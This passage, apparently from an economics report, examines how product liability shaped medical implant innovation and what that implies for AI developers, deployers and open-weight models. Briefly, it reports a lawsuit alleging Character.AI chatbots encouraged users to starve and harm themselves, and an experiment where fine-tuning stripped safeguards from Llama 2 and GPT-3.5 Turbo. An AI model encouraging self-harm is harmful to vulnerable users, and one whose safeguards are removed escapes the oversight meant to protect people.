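The two groups of patents had followed similar trends before 1990, which makes the comparison more convincing. The fall affected large firms as well as small ones, and important inventions as well as minor ones. It was smallest, at about 18%, among the six firms with the most patents, which could more easily offer suppliers indemnities or buy materials abroad.

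However, the decline in patents began in 1990, two years before Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying permanent implants. Implant makers may have expected to lose their suppliers, but they may also have feared lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo tried to separate these explanations by comparing American implant makers with foreign ones. Both faced American law when they sold in the United States, but foreign firms could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Implant patents fell much further among American firms. The withdrawal of suppliers therefore seems to explain much of the decline, though probably not all of it.

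A fall in patents doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. Vitek's implant had also been a promising new product, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have failed as badly. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they stress that the figure is only illustrative and doesn't fully count the benefit of fewer failures.

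### The 1998 shield for suppliers

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Congress found that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but that suppliers had stopped selling partly because of the cost of lawsuits. Under the Act, a supplier of materials or parts is liable to a patient only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet agreed or published specifications. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case before the patient's lawyers can demand most of the supplier's documents.

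The Act doesn't fully protect negligent suppliers. After a judgment against the manufacturer, the court can bring a supplier back into the case if it finds that the supplier's negligence helped cause the harm and that the patient is unlikely to collect full damages from the other defendants. This is close to residual liability, but only for negligent suppliers. The Act also prevents a company from avoiding liability by making implants through a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary can't pay, the court can treat a supplier with the same owner as if it were the manufacturer.

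Implant patents by American firms returned to their earlier level relative to other device patents four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence, because manufacturers had also found new materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. Patents didn't rise above that level to make up for the lost years, so the research seems to have been lost rather than delayed.

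The shield provided no compensation for patients whose implant maker was bankrupt and whose supplier had done nothing wrong. In 1986, Congress had limited vaccine manufacturers' liability but also created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Like insurance, such a fund encourages care only if each manufacturer's contributions depend on how safe its products are.

An AI version of the Act could also discourage developers from making precise promises about safety. A developer that was liable only when its model failed to meet published specifications could reduce its liability by writing vague ones. A polymer buyer can insist on a standard grade of material, but no equally clear standard exists for a model's behaviour.

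### When liability increases research

Most of the other evidence suggests that liability encourages research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using liability insurance costs to measure their exposure. Greater liability went with more product research when these costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%.

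Their study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the implant study, because it compared different firms in the same period. A firm that makes complicated and dangerous products may spend more on both research and insurance. Research spending also includes work on products that are faster or cheaper but no safer. However, the link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing number of lawsuits over defective designs at the time.

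Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied state laws that limited the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers. These laws reduced patents for medical devices, especially in fields where doctors faced the most malpractice claims. In a 2016 draft of the paper, they estimated that caps on damages for harms such as pain and suffering reduced these patents by about 14%. Doctors who may have to pay for injuries have more reason to buy devices that prevent them, so manufacturers have more reason to invent those devices.

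The study is good evidence that holding users liable can lead their suppliers to do more research. Similarly, a hospital that must pay for an AI assistant's mistakes may want better models and monitoring tools, which developers can profit from supplying. But patent counts include inventions that nobody uses, so the study doesn't show that patients became safer.

A third study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), covers lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves. It followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a major lawsuit was active, usually for about seven years, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device in the same category. Its patenting and its applications in other categories didn't fall. The rate of new products returned to its earlier level about two years after the litigation ended.

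One reason for the delay may be that a patient's lawyers can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. The devices that firms did introduce during and after a lawsuit seem to have been safer, since a smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. That share is a more direct measure of safety than a count of patents. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate how likely it was to hurt someone.

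Viscusi describes a manufacturer, G. D. Searle, that left the market instead. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive against four lawsuits. The product brought in only $11 million a year, so the company stopped selling it. Legal costs were about 14% of sales, which is far less extreme than DuPont's position.

### Would AI developers withdraw?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. They expect this mainly where rich suppliers serve many markets, where many buyers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and where the risk is too uncertain for contracts and insurance to cover. The largest AI developers and their start-up customers fit the first two conditions well. The third probably holds for new uses of AI agents, but less so for routine tasks such as summarising documents.

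However, AI developers usually earn far more from each business customer than DuPont earned from an implant. Suppose a hospital pays a developer €10,000 a year and the developer keeps half of it as profit. If an accident would cost the developer €100,000, serving the hospital is worthwhile as long as the chance of having to pay is below 5% a year. At the same profit margin, a small clinic that pays €240 a year is worth serving only if the chance is below about one in 800. Liability is therefore more likely to lead developers to stop serving small customers than large ones, unless they can charge small customers more for dangerous uses.

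A developer that runs its own model can also monitor its customers, block dangerous requests and correct the model after release. DuPont, which supplied the polymer for Vitek's jaw implants, couldn't watch how surgeons used them or repair its material inside a patient. The developer can therefore keep serving hospitals but refuse, for example, to let an agent change a prescription. These powers make complete withdrawal less likely, but they also make it easier to argue that the developer should have prevented the harm.

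Some restrictions, such as Google Cloud's ban on using AI agents for high-risk activities, already look like partial withdrawal, though Google may have had reasons other than liability.

Character.AI responded to legal trouble by taking more care. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that the company has since added safety measures and that he couldn't reproduce the behaviour. This fits the theory, since chatbots are the company's main business and it can't abandon them as cheaply as DuPont abandoned implants. But public criticism may have led to the same changes.

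Liability could also affect where developers sell. A developer would lose less by leaving a country with 1% of its customers than by leaving the whole European Union. A small country that removed the development-risk defence for AI would therefore be more likely to lose access to some models than the Union would if it did the same.

### Moving to open-weight models

Implant makers struggled to find another supplier when DuPont stopped selling to them. An AI deployer that loses access to a model, or faces a higher fee, can often run an open-weight model instead. Many deployers already use one. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026.

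Deployers would have good reasons to use open-weight models even if the law never changed, so this popularity isn't evidence that they are trying to avoid liability. In July 2026, a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Some open-weight models, such as Qwen, also have rich developers.

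The problem arises when a deployer chooses a model because it has no developer able to pay damages. Suppose residual liability works well for hosted models, so the developer and deployer both take care, and the deployer bears the full cost of 11 through fees, its own care and damages. An equally useful open model is free, but it lacks the hosted model's safety measure and has no solvent developer.

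| Deployer | Its expected cost with the open model | Does it switch? | Total cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable, with assets of at least 100 | 12 | No | 11 |
| Liable, with assets of 15 | 3 | Yes | 20 |
| Not liable | 0 | Yes | 20 |

A rich deployer stays with the hosted model because, if it switched, it would have to pay for the extra accidents itself. A poor deployer takes no care and switches to a model whose developer can't pay, so the total cost is as high as if nobody were liable. Residual liability was most useful for deployers with few assets, but they also gain the most by switching.

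Switching also means the developer can no longer shut down a dangerous system built on its model, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that the developer may stop releasing improved versions or release them on stricter terms. A deployer could then have to find and fix new safety problems alone.

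The difference in safety may be smaller than this suggests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Making developers of open models liable would help only if they could pay, and it might persuade those that could to stop releasing their weights. Deployers could still use the versions they had already downloaded. They would find it harder to avoid a requirement to carry insurance, because it would apply whichever model they used. If insurers charged more to cover models with weak safety training, a deployer with little money would also save less by switching to one.
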